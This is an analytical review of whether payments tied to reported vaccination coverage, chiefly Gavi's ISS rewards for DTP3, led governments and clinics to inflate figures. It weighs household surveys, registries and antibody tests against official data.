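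The Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), which Sandefur and Glassman helped write, stated the finding more strongly. According to the report, over-reporting of DTP3 rose after Gavi introduced ISS while over-reporting of measles stayed constant, so misreporting was "specific to the vaccines incentivized by GAVI". The claim about measles holds only for the measure in the report's chart, the ratio of official to survey coverage. That ratio can stay the same while the gap in percentage points widens. If official measles coverage is always 1.1 times the survey figure, the gap is 5 points when the survey finds 50% and 7 points when it finds 70%.

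The same report also cautions that ISS did not cause all the errors in clinic data, "or perhaps even most". Other sources of error it lists are clinics that reported doses delivered to them instead of doses given, repeat vaccinations, and population estimates that programme managers made without using the census. Mothers may also under-report vaccines that need several doses, which would affect DTP3 but not the first measles dose. If more families had lost their cards after 2000, the DTP3 gap could have widened more than the measles gap for that reason alone.

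### Schools paid by the pupil

Sandefur and Glassman found a similar pattern in education, where the payments came from governments instead of a donor. When African governments abolished fees for primary school, many replaced them with central grants paid to schools per enrolled pupil. The researchers compared official enrolment with 46 household surveys in 21 countries. Official figures were about 2.4 points above the surveys before countries abolished fees, and the gap widened by about 10 points afterwards.

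The most striking case was Kenya, where official enrolment rose from 56% to 74% between 1998 and 2003, the year the country abolished fees, while enrolment in household surveys fell from 82% to 79%. The official figure was below the survey figure in both years, so part of its rise may have come from the ministry counting pupils it had previously missed. Tanzania abolished fees in 2001, and between 1999 and 2004 its enrolment rose by 37 points in official figures and 38 points in surveys. Paying per head therefore did not always inflate the count, even when the money went directly to the people doing the counting.

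Sandefur and Glassman thought that schools had misled their own governments in education, while governments had misreported vaccination to a foreign donor. The school grants fit the first interpretation well, because the head teacher who counted the pupils received the money. The vaccination regression cannot show who inflated the count, because it uses only national totals. Gavi's audits had found that most discrepancies arose between the clinic and the district, well below the ministry that received the reward. A ministry could have encouraged this by pressing districts for higher figures, but some ministries may have been as badly misled as Gavi.

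### Similar gaps for all vaccines

Dolan and MacNeil (2017), of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, tested more directly whether attention explained the over-reporting in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*. They suspected that clinics inflated DTP3 more than other vaccines, both because supervisors watched it and because donors had paid for it. They compared administrative coverage for infants of 2009 to 2013 with 71 DHS and UNICEF surveys, matching the figures to the children each survey covered.

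The median gap for DTP3 was 27 points. For the other vaccines it ranged from 26 points for BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine given at birth, to 30 points for the first measles dose. When Dolan and MacNeil subtracted each vaccine's gap from the DTP3 gap in the same country and year, the results clustered around zero. The pattern also held within groups of countries:

| Country income | Range of median gaps across the vaccines |
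|---|---|
| Low | 27 to 34 points |
| Lower middle | 27 to 33 points |
| Upper middle | 8 to 15 points |

Gaps between reported and surveyed coverage were wider in countries eligible for Gavi's support than in others, but again this was true of every vaccine. The difference is not evidence of a payment effect, because Gavi supports poor countries, which tend to have weaker records and older censuses. The similar gaps for DTP3 and BCG are better evidence, and they count against a payment effect. Few donors judge a programme by BCG, so if attention to DTP3 had led clinics to inflate it, the DTP3 gap should have been clearly wider than the BCG gap.

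Dolan and MacNeil measured the size of the gap after 2008, while Sandefur and Glassman measured how it changed after 2000, so their apparently contradictory results could both be correct. If the measles gap was wider than the DTP3 gap in the 1990s, payment could have widened the DTP3 gap until the two were equal. Dolan and MacNeil had no data from before Gavi to check this.

The incentive also changed during the years Dolan and MacNeil studied, because from 2012 Gavi's new grants paid for measles doses as well as DTP3. If payment caused the over-reporting, the difference between DTP3 and measles should be smaller for the infants of 2012 and 2013 than for those of 2005. They mentioned the new grants as a possible influence on their results.

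Over-reporting of DTP3 from earlier years should have persisted, however, because a ministry could remove it only by reporting a fall in coverage. If ISS had inflated DTP3 by 15 or 20 points more than other vaccines across many countries, some trace should have remained in 2009. An effect of 2 to 5 points would be much harder to detect, because the median gaps for the five vaccines already differed by up to 4 points.

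The polio comparison could miss even a large effect. Children usually get their third polio dose at the same visit as DTP3, so a nurse who invents a visit to raise the DTP3 count will probably record a polio dose too. The gap between reported and surveyed coverage would then widen for both vaccines. Measles and BCG are better comparisons because the first measles dose usually requires a separate visit some months later and BCG is due at birth.

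Dolan and MacNeil's gaps are also larger than the true over-reporting, because they counted a survey dose only if the interviewer saw it recorded on a vaccination card. Suppose 80% of a country's infants have had three doses and the government correctly reports 80%. If 30% of families cannot produce a card, and their children are vaccinated as often as others, the survey will count only 56%. That is a 24-point gap with no over-reporting. Missing cards could account for much of the 27-point median gap.

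Counting only cards avoids errors of memory, which could affect DTP3 more than single-dose vaccines. But when a family has lost a child's card, the survey misses all of that child's vaccines. This adds a similar amount to every gap and makes the gaps look proportionally more alike. A 5-point difference between DTP3 and the other vaccines would be obvious if the others had a gap of 5 points, but is easy to overlook when their gap is 27. Dolan and MacNeil's data are therefore good evidence that the gap for DTP3 was not much larger than for other vaccines after 2008, but poor evidence about a difference of only a few points, like the one Sandefur and Glassman found.

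### Coverage rose in the surveys too

Payment could have produced both real vaccinations and false reports, since a ministry could spend ISS money on outreach and inflate its count in the same year. In *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019) estimated the effect of Gavi as a whole on coverage from 1995 to 2016. They compared 51 countries that were eligible for its support throughout with 37 lower-middle-income countries that were never eligible.

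Jaupart and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in countries without Gavi support from the change in countries with it. Lim and colleagues had similarly compared members of ISS with countries yet to join. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without Gavi. Jaupart and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' trends before 2000, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

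For their main analysis they used WHO/UNICEF estimates, which often follow governments' reports. They knew that critics had accused Gavi's recipients of inflating DTP figures, so they repeated the analysis using only DHS data:

| Data | Effect on DTP coverage (95% interval) | Effect on measles coverage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| WHO/UNICEF estimates | 12.0 points (6.6 to 17.5) | 8.8 points (3.6 to 14.0) |
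| DHS surveys | 8.2 points (2.5 to 14.0) | 11.2 points (5.2 to 17.2) |

Jaupart and colleagues took the survey results as evidence that misreporting did not explain their main findings. The surveys support a real increase in vaccination. The estimated DTP effect was almost a third smaller with survey data than with WHO/UNICEF estimates, while the measles effect was larger. Over-reporting of the paid vaccine would produce this pattern. But the intervals are wide and overlap, and fewer countries had DHS data, so the difference might come from chance or from the choice of countries.

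The estimated effect also depends on which controls and countries are included. When Jaupart and colleagues controlled for schooling, urbanisation and political rights, the DTP effect in the WHO/UNICEF data fell to 6.8 points. It was 7.2 points when they excluded countries that had started below 60% coverage, which had the most room to improve. Controlling for other health aid barely changed the estimate.

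None of these estimates isolates the effect of ISS, because Gavi also bought vaccines, supplied syringes and paid for other improvements to health services. But Jaupart and colleagues found that Gavi's money for general systems support, the category closest to ISS, had a larger effect on coverage than its money for new vaccines. That result fits the view that cash for bicycles and refrigerators reached more children than free vaccine did.

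### Countries just under the income limit

Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates*, found no benefit to DTP coverage from Gavi's aid. They used Gavi's original income limit of $1,000 a head as a natural experiment. A country with an income of $980 a head is much like one with $1,020, but only the poorer one qualified for support. According to the Center for Global Development's *Understanding Gavi's Impact on Vaccination Rates*, the chance that a country received Gavi aid in a given year was about 20% just above the limit and over 80% just below it. If the aid raised coverage, coverage should also be higher just below the limit.

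The estimated jump was almost exactly zero for DTP and hepatitis B vaccines, and zero for measles, for which Gavi gave little support. Dykstra and colleagues found signs of an effect for newer, more expensive vaccines, but these results were less certain. They concluded that Gavi had mostly replaced cheap vaccines that governments near the limit would have bought themselves. This was almost unavoidable in countries that already vaccinated most children, because a government that kept buying its own vaccine would have had more doses than infants.

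DTP vaccine cost about 10 cents a child in 2001, while Chee and colleagues estimated that it cost $23 or more to reach one more child. ISS money could pay for transport and staff, so it could have had a larger effect than Gavi's vaccine supplies. But until about 2005 ISS was open only to countries with DTP coverage below 80%, and many countries near the income limit were already above that.

Dykstra and colleagues found that Gavi's aid had no benefit for DTP coverage in countries just under the limit. Their data came from WHO, UNICEF and other agencies, so if those countries had inflated their DTP reports, some of the inflation would probably have appeared as a benefit of the aid. The result is consistent with payment causing over-reporting mainly in poorer countries with weaker records, but also with payment causing none.

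Jaupart and colleagues argued that the method included too few countries near the limit to detect a moderate effect. When they applied their own method to countries selected by Dykstra and colleagues' criteria, they found significant increases in DTP and measles coverage, about half as large as in their main analysis. The disagreement is partly about which countries matter, since Dykstra and colleagues said their results could not rule out a larger effect in the poorest countries, which received about three-quarters of Gavi's programme money.

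### Comparing vaccines within a country

Shastry and Tortorice (2021), in *Effective Foreign Aid*, thought that Jaupart and colleagues had relied too heavily on a single event, the founding of Gavi, and had found implausibly large falls in child deaths, perhaps because the two groups of countries already had different trends. They considered Dykstra and colleagues' method sound but limited to the least poor of Gavi's countries.

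Shastry and Tortorice's own method compares vaccines that Gavi funded with vaccines it did not, in the same country and for children born in the same year. Senegal began to receive Gavi's money for measles-rubella vaccine in 2013. According to surveys, its measles vaccine coverage rose by 5.6 percentage points between 2011 and 2015, while coverage with BCG, which Gavi did not fund there, rose by 1.8. In Niger, which had no Gavi funding for either vaccine in those years, coverage with each rose by 7.4 points. The estimated effect in this example is the extra 3.8 points in Senegal. Shastry and Tortorice averaged many such comparisons and found that Gavi's support raised coverage with a vaccine by 3 points. The effect was 10 to 20 points for pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines, which few of these countries had used before.

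This comparison is similar to Sandefur and Glassman's use of measles and has a similar limit. Because Shastry and Tortorice compared vaccines within a country, their estimate excludes any effect common to all vaccines. If a district bought a motorcycle with ISS money and its nurses reached more villages, coverage of every vaccine would rise, but the estimate would not include that gain. The 3 points are therefore an estimate of the effect of funding a particular vaccine, and the total effect of ISS could have been larger or smaller.

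The evidence that more children were actually vaccinated is strongest for Gavi's work as a whole in the poorer countries, where Jaupart and colleagues found increases in household surveys as well as in official figures. The evidence for ISS is indirect. Lim and colleagues' figure of 7.4 million additional children does not measure the effect of ISS, because some of those infants would have been vaccinated without it, particularly in countries with growing populations.

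### Dividing the gap

By the University of Washington's figures, official DTP3 coverage worldwide was 12 points above survey coverage when Gavi began and 16 points above it in 2006. Payment could have caused at most the 4-point increase, or a quarter of the 2006 gap, because the other 12 points were there before payment began. If the African pattern held elsewhere, only about half of the increase was specific to DTP3, which would lower the maximum share to about an eighth. The share was presumably higher in the countries that received ISS money, since the worldwide figures include many that did not.

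Gavi paid for growth, however, and payment explains much more of the excess in reported growth. Governments in ISS reported 6.5 million more additional children than Lim and colleagues found in the surveys. If half of that excess was specific to DTP3, Gavi paid about $65 million for about 3.25 million children, at $20 each. Under Sandefur and Glassman's larger estimate of 4.5 points, nearly all of the 6.5 million would be specific to DTP3. Both calculations are rough, because Sandefur and Glassman studied 41 African countries, while Lim and colleagues studied 51 countries in several regions.

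Weak records and bad population figures can account for most of the gap between official and surveyed coverage levels. They explain why official figures exceeded surveys before 2000, why the gap was similar for BCG, measles and DTP3 after 2008, and why it was much smaller in richer countries. They could also explain the part of the widening that DTP3 shared with measles, for instance if census projections grew more out of date. But payment might have caused some of that shared widening. A clinic that invented a child to raise its DTP3 count might have recorded a measles dose for the same child, so the comparison with measles would subtract some of the false reporting that ISS had caused.

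Attention to DTP3 in particular probably added little to the level of over-reporting, because the gap between reported and surveyed coverage was nearly as large for BCG. Pressure on the whole programme could have inflated reported coverage for every vaccine, as it may have done in the 1980s, but comparing vaccines cannot distinguish this from poor record-keeping. It also cannot separate the effect of the $20 payment from that of the closer scrutiny of DTP3 that came with joining ISS. To separate those effects, Gavi would have had to monitor DTP3 equally closely in two groups of similar countries and pay only one group.

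## Errors in the household surveys

Every estimate of over-reporting so far compares reported coverage with household surveys, but surveys have errors too. If surveys always found coverage 10 percentage points below the truth, a government that reported accurately would appear to exaggerate by 10 points, though the gap would stay the same from year to year.

### Lost cards and mothers' memory

Interviewers often do not see a child's vaccination card. *Inequalities in ownership and availability of home-based vaccination records* combined national surveys since 2010 from 82 low- and middle-income countries, covering 465,060 children aged 6 to 35 months. Interviewers saw a card for 67.8% of them. Another 12.8% reportedly had a card that the family did not show, 9.2% had lost theirs, and 10.2% had never received one. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, interviewers saw a card for only 24.5%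 of children.

For the other children, the survey depends on what the mother remembers. Dansereau, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of the agreement of recall, home-based records, facility records*, collected 27 studies from poorer countries that had checked the same children against at least two sources:

| Comparison | Median difference in coverage | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers' memory against cards | +1 point | −43 to +17 |
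| Mothers' memory against clinic records | +5 points | −29 to +34 |
| Cards against clinic records | +17 points | −61 to +21 |
| Mothers' memory against antibodies in the blood | −20 points | −32 to +2 |

The last two rows are based on two papers each. The medians in the first two rows are small, but individual studies found large errors in both directions, so applying an average correction would make some surveys less accurate.

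Mothers tended to overstate coverage with a first dose, but for second and third doses their reports were closer to the records or below them. In three studies, Dansereau and colleagues could compare vaccination cards with mothers' memories for several vaccines. In all three, memory understated coverage most for DTP3, the vaccine on which Gavi based its payments. The understatement was 7 points in one study, 14 in another and more than 40 in the third.

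Some of the answers are guesses. Once a mother has said that her child had the vaccine, the DHS and UNICEF questionnaires usually require a number of doses and offer no "don't know" option, so she and the interviewer have to settle on a figure. In a study from Sudan, the treatment of "don't know" answers changed the coverage estimate by nearly 20 percentage points. This is the closest the review comes to measuring invented answers. The review compared sources for children whom researchers had found, so it cannot show how often interviewers make up whole interviews.

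Dansereau and colleagues considered vaccination cards and caregivers' memory good enough for tracking national trends, but possibly unsuitable for deciding whether a country has earned a payment. WHO's advisers had given the same warning in 2011.

Researchers can check a mother's memory against a card only if the family still has one. *Childhood Immunization in Ethiopia*, a study of mothers in one town, had to leave out the 51% of mothers who could not produce a card. Families who keep the card may take more interest in vaccination and remember it better. In Laos, *Seroprevalence of diphtheria and tetanus antibodies among children and adolescents* reported high agreement between memory and cards, though four of the six people who recalled no vaccination had one recorded on their card.

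The share of families with cards can also change quickly. In two poor settlements in Nairobi, interviewers saw a card for 61.8% of children in 2008 and 31.8% in 2009 (*Do inequalities exist in the disadvantaged populations?*). If recall understated DTP3 coverage by 14 percentage points among children without cards, a fall that large would lower the survey's coverage estimate by about 4 points even if vaccination had not changed.

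### Cards that health workers filled in falsely

A card can also record doses that the child never had. Bakare, Salako and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and investigating reasons for inaccuracies in vaccine card records*, studied a rural district in Jigawa state, northern Nigeria. For each of 4,258 cards, interviewers asked the child's mother or other caregiver whether the card was right, and photographed it so that supervisors could check the entries. Caregivers said that 10.4% of the cards were wrong.

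Among the cards that caregivers disputed, 213 doses were missing from the cards and 193 recorded doses had not been given. These errors nearly cancelled out, so coverage calculated from the cards was within a percentage point of coverage calculated from caregivers' accounts for every vaccine. But the caregivers had the card in front of them when they answered, and more than half of the children in the wider survey had no card.

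The reasons for false entries are more worrying. Some health workers filled in cards before a session and then ran out of vaccine. Others completed cards for families who refused vaccination. One health worker described spending two days visiting villages with the head of the clinic to complete children's cards before a supervisor's quality survey, which they "passed greatly". A father said that his family had shown a supervisor the full card of a child who had died, instead of a living sibling's, and had received 2,000 naira.

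A false entry on a vaccination card raises survey coverage, unlike a false mark on a tally sheet. If a clinic falsifies both the cards and the tally sheets, the survey matches the report and does not detect the over-reporting.

### A registry in Kenya

Researchers in Kilifi County, on the Kenyan coast, had much better information than a survey provides. They counted everyone living in part of the county in 2000, and fieldworkers have since visited each household about every four months to record births, deaths and moves. From 2009, staff at the vaccination clinics in and around the area also entered each child's doses on a laptop and matched the child to the population register. The researchers therefore knew how many children lived in the area and which of them had received each dose.

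Adetifa, Karia and colleagues (2018), in *Coverage and timeliness of vaccination and the validity of routine estimates*, compared the registry's figures for children aged 12 to 23 months in 2014 with the county's results in that year's DHS and with its administrative coverage:

| Vaccine | Registry | DHS | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG (tuberculosis) | 93.4% | 94.3% | 98.4% |
| DTP3 | 91.7% | 87.5% | 91.4% |
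| Third polio dose | 91.4% | 84.7% | 92.6% |
| Third pneumococcal dose | 91.5% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| First measles dose | 84.0% | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| All of these | 81.4% | 71.5% | 67.2% |

In Kilifi, the DHS estimates were 4 to 7 points too low for the vaccines that need three doses and about right for the two that need one. Mothers forgetting later doses could explain this pattern. So could chance, because the DHS included only 144 children there. The DHS margin of error for DTP3 was 81.0% to 92.4%, which includes the registry's figure. For polio, the upper limit was 90.2%, just below the registry's figure.

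The DHS estimate of the share of children who had received every vaccine was 10 points too low. A single forgotten dose means a child is not counted as fully vaccinated, so small errors for each vaccine add up. The administrative estimate was 14 points too low because clinic totals do not show which doses went to the same child.

Apart from the 5-point error for BCG, administrative coverage of each vaccine was accurate to about a point. Adetifa and colleagues warned that this close match might be luck. The figures for single clinics ranged from 52% to 145% for DTP3 and from 20% to 384% for BCG, probably in part because families do not always use the nearest clinic. Such errors cancel out when officials add up a whole county. Clinics where researchers record every dose may also keep better records than most. Kilifi shows that administrative data can be more accurate than a small survey, but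 one county in one year is weak evidence about countries that were reporting coverage of nearly 100%.

Surveys of one-year-olds also overestimate coverage because they miss the infants who died, who were less likely to have had their vaccines. When Adetifa and colleagues used the registry to follow every child from birth, DTP3 coverage was about 2 percentage points lower than among the survivors. Infant mortality in the area was low, at 20 deaths per 1,000 births, so the error is probably larger in countries where more infants die.

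Surveys also tend to miss families who move around. Adetifa and colleagues could not measure the effect because they excluded children who had moved into the area, whose earlier vaccinations they could not verify. If such families have 5% of a country's infants, and 40% of those infants are vaccinated compared with 75% of the rest, true coverage is about 73%. A survey that misses these families would overstate it by about 2 points.

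### Twenty years of conflicting surveys in Ethiopia

Kilifi's DHS was off by a few points. In Ethiopia, national surveys taken a year apart differed by 24 to 35 points. *Estimation of Ethiopia’s immunization coverage* sets out the DHS results alongside those of special surveys that covered only vaccination:

| Year of coverage | Survey | Children with a card or clinic record | Survey DTP3 | Administrative DTP3 |
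|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2000 DHS | 27% | 21% | 40% |
| 2000 | 2001 vaccination survey | 52% | 56% | 42% |
| 2004 | 2005 DHS | 37% | 32% | 66% |
| 2005 | 2006 vaccination survey | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| 2010 | 2011 DHS | 29% | 36% | 86% |
| 2011 | 2012 vaccination survey | 63% | 60% | 87% |
| 2015 | 2016 DHS | 57% | 53% | 96% |

Sampling error was too small to explain the differences. The standard errors of the 2011 and 2012 surveys were 1.9 and 2.5 points, so chance alone would rarely make their estimates differ by more than about 6 points.

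Ethiopia's Central Statistical Agency carried out the 2011 DHS with ICF International, an American company. The 2012 vaccination survey, which produced a higher figure, was a joint project of the statistics agency, a national health research institute, WHO, UNICEF, the Gates Foundation and the health ministry, which is responsible for vaccinating children. The 2006 and 2012 surveys were also meant to verify DHS results that had surprised the ministry. If a government orders a second survey only when the first is disappointing, it will tend to end up with higher estimates, even if everyone involved is honest.

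The ministry's role is not the only explanation. Interviewers in the 2012 survey went to the nearest clinic to look for the records of children without a card. They found records for 595 children whose mothers had also answered from memory. The clinic records showed that 77.6% of these children had had three doses, compared with 47.4% according to their mothers.

If mothers of children without a document understated coverage by 30 points, that error could account for most of the difference between the 2011 and 2012 surveys. These children made up 71% of those in the 2011 DHS, so correcting the error would add 21 points and raise the DHS figure from 36% to 57%, close to the 60% found a year later. This correction is probably too large, because children without a clinic record are more likely to be unvaccinated. Even with it, the DHS figure is 29 points below the administrative one.

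For the first pair of surveys, the same correction raises 21% only to 43%, well short of 56%. The 2001 survey did not use strict random sampling, so its figure may be too high. WHO and UNICEF still relied on it. Because it was 14 points above administrative coverage, they assumed that Ethiopia's clinics were under-reporting and added 14 points to the administrative figures. The 2005 DHS then found 32%. After the 2006 survey came within 3 points of the clinics' figure, WHO and UNICEF accepted the administrative data without adjustment until the next survey, in 2011. In those six years, Gavi awarded Ethiopia $13.96 million in ISS rewards, equivalent to 698,000 additional children at $20 each.

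The two kinds of survey disagreed about the level of coverage, but neither showed the steep rise that the clinics reported. Between 2004 and 2010, DHS coverage rose by 4 points and administrative coverage by 20, so the gap between them widened by 16 points. Between 2005 and 2011, coverage in the vaccination surveys fell by 6 points while administrative coverage rose by 18, so the gap widened by 24 points. The stricter sampling in 2012 may explain part of the 24 points. Some of the 698,000 children were probably real, because the number of infants was growing.

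In 2017 researchers interviewed 106 managers of regional and local vaccination programmes. Most distrusted the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), and one preferred the vaccination surveys because their results fell between the DHS and the clinics' reports. But managers in every region also mentioned staff who inflated their reports to gain recognition or promotion.

Surveys in Nigeria also disagreed. A UNICEF survey in 2016–17 found DTP3 coverage of 34%, and the 2018 DHS found 57%, though each had a standard error below 2 points. An analysis by Dong and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the weights given to each state. In a hypothetical country with two states, where coverage is 20% in one and 80% in the other, national coverage is 50% if the states count equally and 38% if the first counts for 70%.

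### COVID-19 vaccination

Official figures for COVID-19 vaccination coverage were often lower than survey figures. Markhof, Wollburg and Zezza, in *Are Vaccination Campaigns Misinformed?*, compared phone surveys with government records in 36 low- and middle-income countries and found that coverage was 47% higher in the surveys on average. At that ratio, a country with an official figure of 15% would have a survey figure of 22%.

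To find out how much of the gap came from the surveys, the researchers ran six experiments in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda, changing one feature of the survey at a time. The phone surveys had usually interviewed one well-informed member of each household, often its head, and these people were older and more often male than the population. When interviewers chose an adult at random, or asked about everyone in the household, the gap shrank by 42%. Telling people beforehand that the interviewer expected them to be vaccinated, or unvaccinated, made no difference, and neither did interviewing them in person instead of by phone.

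After these corrections, survey estimates in sub-Saharan Africa were still 9 percentage points above the official figures, when most of these countries had officially vaccinated barely 15% of their people. In *Did COVID-19 vaccination in Africa progress quicker than we thought?*, Markhof attributes much of the remaining gap to late and patchy official records. Two-thirds of the region's countries went at least two months without an update, and more than half reported jumps of at least 5 points at once. Markhof could not test the official records as rigorously as the surveys, so this explanation is less certain than the finding about respondents.

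A childhood vaccination survey should not have the same problem with respondents, because interviewers ask mothers about each young child.

### Blood tests for antibodies

Without relying on a card, a memory or a tally sheet, a blood test can show whether a child has been vaccinated. Tetanus antibodies are the most useful to test for. The DTP vaccine contains a harmless form of the tetanus toxin, which causes the body to make these antibodies. Babies also get some from their mothers, but those disappear by the age of one, so tetanus antibodies in a one-year-old come from vaccination.

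Travassos, Beyene and colleagues (2016), in *Immunization Coverage Surveys and Linked Biomarker Serosurveys in Three Regions in Ethiopia*, combined blood tests with a coverage survey in 2013. Their interviewers used cards, clinic registers and mothers' memories, and medical staff then took blood from the same children. The results for those aged 12 to 23 months were:

| District | Administrative DTP3 (2012) | Survey DTP3 | Children with tetanus antibodies |
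|---|---|---|---|
| Hintalo Wajerate | 90% | 87% | 93% |
| Arbegona | 80% | 41% | 60% |
| Assaieta | 85% | 35% | 53% |

Antibody tests and the survey both showed much higher coverage in Hintalo Wajerate than in the other two districts, while the administrative figures were similar for all three. In the two weaker districts, the antibody result was 18 or 19 percentage points above the survey and 20 or 32 points below the administrative figure, so the survey undercounted vaccinated children and the administrative data overcounted them. Much of the survey's error came from mothers' recall. In Arbegona, mothers of children without documents reported three doses for 9% of them, but 41% had antibodies.

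The true DTP3 figure was probably lower than the antibody result, because a child can test positive after fewer than three doses. In Arbegona, 8 of the 13 children with one documented dose tested positive. The result also depends on the threshold for a positive test. The laboratory later adopted a lower one, which raised Arbegona's figure for 2013 from 60% to 73% and Assaieta's from 53% to 60%, both still below administrative coverage.

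Campbell, Pasetti and colleagues (2021), in *Linked vaccination coverage surveys plus serosurveys among Ethiopian toddlers*, repeated the exercise in the same districts in 2016, after a project to improve their vaccination services. For the three districts together, using the lower threshold in both years:

| Measure | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with tetanus antibodies | 76.8% | 87.8% |
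| DTP3 from documents and memory | 55.8% | 64.4% |
| DTP3 from documents only | 50.0% | 41.9% |

A survey that accepted only documents would have found that coverage fell by 8 points, while the share of children with antibodies rose by 11 points. Campbell and colleagues suggested that more careful record-keeping had removed false entries, or that clinics had run short of cards. In either case, the error in the documents-only figure had changed within three years. Counting mothers' memories as well as documents gave a lower figure than the antibody tests but almost the same increase.

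Elsewhere, blood tests have suggested that surveys overstate protection. *Tetanus seroprotection among children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2013–2014* found that only about half of the children with three reported doses had protective levels of tetanus antibodies. Some of the reported doses may never have been given, or heat or freezing may have spoiled the vaccine, and a blood test cannot distinguish between these explanations. By contrast, *Tetanus and Diphtheria Seroprotection among Children Younger Than 15 Years in Nigeria* found that in 2018 more children had tetanus antibodies than had DTP3 in the survey. This is probably partly because some children had received incomplete courses and some older children had received a meningitis vaccine that contains a tetanus component during campaigns.

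### Which errors could explain the 2008 gap

Several survey errors would have led Lim and colleagues to underestimate the gap between reported and survey coverage in 2008. Surveys overestimate coverage when they miss infants who died, miss families who move around, or accept false entries on vaccination cards, and this brings their figures closer to the reported ones. Sampling error is as likely to raise a figure as to lower it, so it cannot explain why most governments reported larger increases than the surveys found.

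Lost cards and forgotten doses could have made the surveys understate coverage, which would widen the gap with official figures. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was about 50 points above survey coverage. If 60% of the children had no card and their mothers understated coverage by 30 points, as in Ethiopia, the survey would be 18 points too low, leaving more than 30 points of the gap unexplained.

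Assuming the same 30-point error, the share of children without a card would have had to rise by about 13 points worldwide to explain why the gap grew by 4 points between 2000 and 2006. The Nairobi figures show that a change of this size can happen locally, but Ethiopia's first three DHS show no sign of one. Interviewers in those surveys saw documents for 27%, 37% and 29% of children, while the gap between administrative and DHS coverage grew from 19 points to 34 and then 50.

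A change in the kind of survey is a more plausible cause of error in single countries. Ethiopia's clinic reports were 14 points below the 2001 vaccination survey and 34 points above the 2005 DHS, a change of 48 points. Measured against the two DHS on either side of those years, the gap widened by only 15 points. Lim and colleagues combined surveys of several kinds, so some of their national figures could contain errors like this. But such errors could produce their main result only if countries switched to surveys with lower figures after joining ISS, and countries joined in different years.

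## Reporting quality and the loss of surveys, 2017 to 2026

Household surveys can be off by several percentage points, and sometimes by far more, but they remained the main check on governments' figures after Gavi changed its payment rules. If that check worked, official coverage should have moved closer to survey coverage. The evidence that it did is mixed, and there have been fewer new surveys since February 2025.

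### Gaps between reports and surveys

Wetherill and colleagues cite a count for 2011 to 2015, when administrative and survey estimates of DTP3 coverage differed by more than 10 percentage points in 32 of the 73 countries (44%) eligible for Gavi's support. WHO and UNICEF use the same margin to decide whether a survey contradicts a report. Countries applying for Gavi's support by then had to show that they reviewed their data every year, assessed their reporting systems in depth from time to time, held regular surveys and had a plan for improvement.

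In an account of its work in 2019, Gavi wrote that the difference between administrative and survey estimates had been "stable since 2017", although it also reported that countries increasingly met its requirements for gathering data and running surveys. Two years is a short time to judge by, because surveys are so infrequent that many of the comparisons in 2019 probably used the same survey as in 2017.

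### Fewer anomalies in the reports

Rau, Lüdecke and colleagues (2022), in *Data quality of reported child immunization coverage in 194 countries*, found a clear improvement on a different measure. They checked the figures that WHO's member states reported for 2000 to 2019 for signs of error, without using surveys. The signs included missing numbers, coverage of 100% or more, and a change of at least 10% from one year to the next. They also compared each country's number of infants with United Nations estimates, and looked for countries that reported at least as many third doses of DTP as first doses, which is unlikely when some families drop out. They flagged a country's report on a vaccine in a given year if it failed a check, although sound official figures could outweigh faulty administrative ones.

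The chance of a flag was 18% over the whole period. It fell by 5.1% a year, or roughly 60% over 19 years, and fell fastest in Africa, by 9.6% a year. Gavi-supported countries did not differ significantly from the average.

The checks test whether a ministry's numbers are consistent with each other, and an inflated count can pass them all. Suppose clinics in a hypothetical country vaccinate 60% of infants but report 80%, with slightly more first doses than third doses and a rise of a point or two each year. These reports would pass. If the government then accepted a survey result and lowered its figure to 62%, the checks would flag the sudden drop, even though this was the first year it reported accurately. Rau and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure accuracy directly because there is no gold standard for coverage.

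Ministries may also get better at passing the checks without counting more accurately. WHO and UNICEF have replaced the spreadsheet that governments used for their yearly report with an online form that checks entries as officials type them. Officials can now change an impossible figure before they submit it, even if they don't know the true one.

DTP3 reports had a 19% chance of being flagged, compared with 9% for reports on the first measles dose. Part of this difference comes from the method, because Rau and colleagues applied more checks to DTP, the only vaccine with a first and third dose to compare. They suggested investigating whether the wide use of DTP coverage to judge programmes also played a part.

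### Larger cuts by WHO and UNICEF

*Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*, a Center for Global Development blog post, reaches a gloomier conclusion by comparing governments' figures with the WHO/UNICEF estimates from 1999 to 2017. In 1999 the two agencies changed the figures of low-income and lower-middle-income countries by less than a percentage point on average, because increases and cuts cancelled out. By 2017 they were cutting low-income countries' figures by six points on average and lower-middle-income countries' by three. They cut more than a quarter of the low-income figures by at least 10 points and raised only 1% by as much. The pattern was the same for vaccines that countries had been using since the 1990s, so the introduction of new vaccines does not explain it.

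The size of the cut that WHO and UNICEF make to reported coverage depends on both how much over-reporting there is and how much of it they detect. Suppose ten governments each over-report by 12 points. If a survey contradicts one of them, the average cut is 1.2 points, and if surveys contradict five, it is 6 points, even though no government has changed its behaviour. The researchers therefore offered the "benign explanation" that WHO and UNICEF had changed their standards while the quality of the reports had stayed the same.

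Stricter checking of this simple kind would also have led the agencies to change more of the figures. But the share they changed for low-income countries fell over the period, to just over half, and the average change across the poorer countries, ignoring direction, stayed at about six points. A change of standards fits these facts better if it mainly removed increases. For example, WHO and UNICEF had once added 14 points to Ethiopia's administrative figures because of a survey without strict random sampling. If they later became less willing to accept weak surveys that found higher coverage than reported, mostly cuts would remain.

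Better record-keeping could have had the same effect. Suppose true coverage in a country is 60%, but clinics tally a fifth more doses than they give, so complete reports would put coverage at 72%. If a third of the reports never reach the ministry, it reports 48%, and WHO and UNICEF raise the figure by 12 points. Once every report arrives, the ministry reports 72% and the agencies cut the figure by 12 points, because missing reports no longer hide the overcounting. This would also explain how Rau and colleagues could find better data in the same years.

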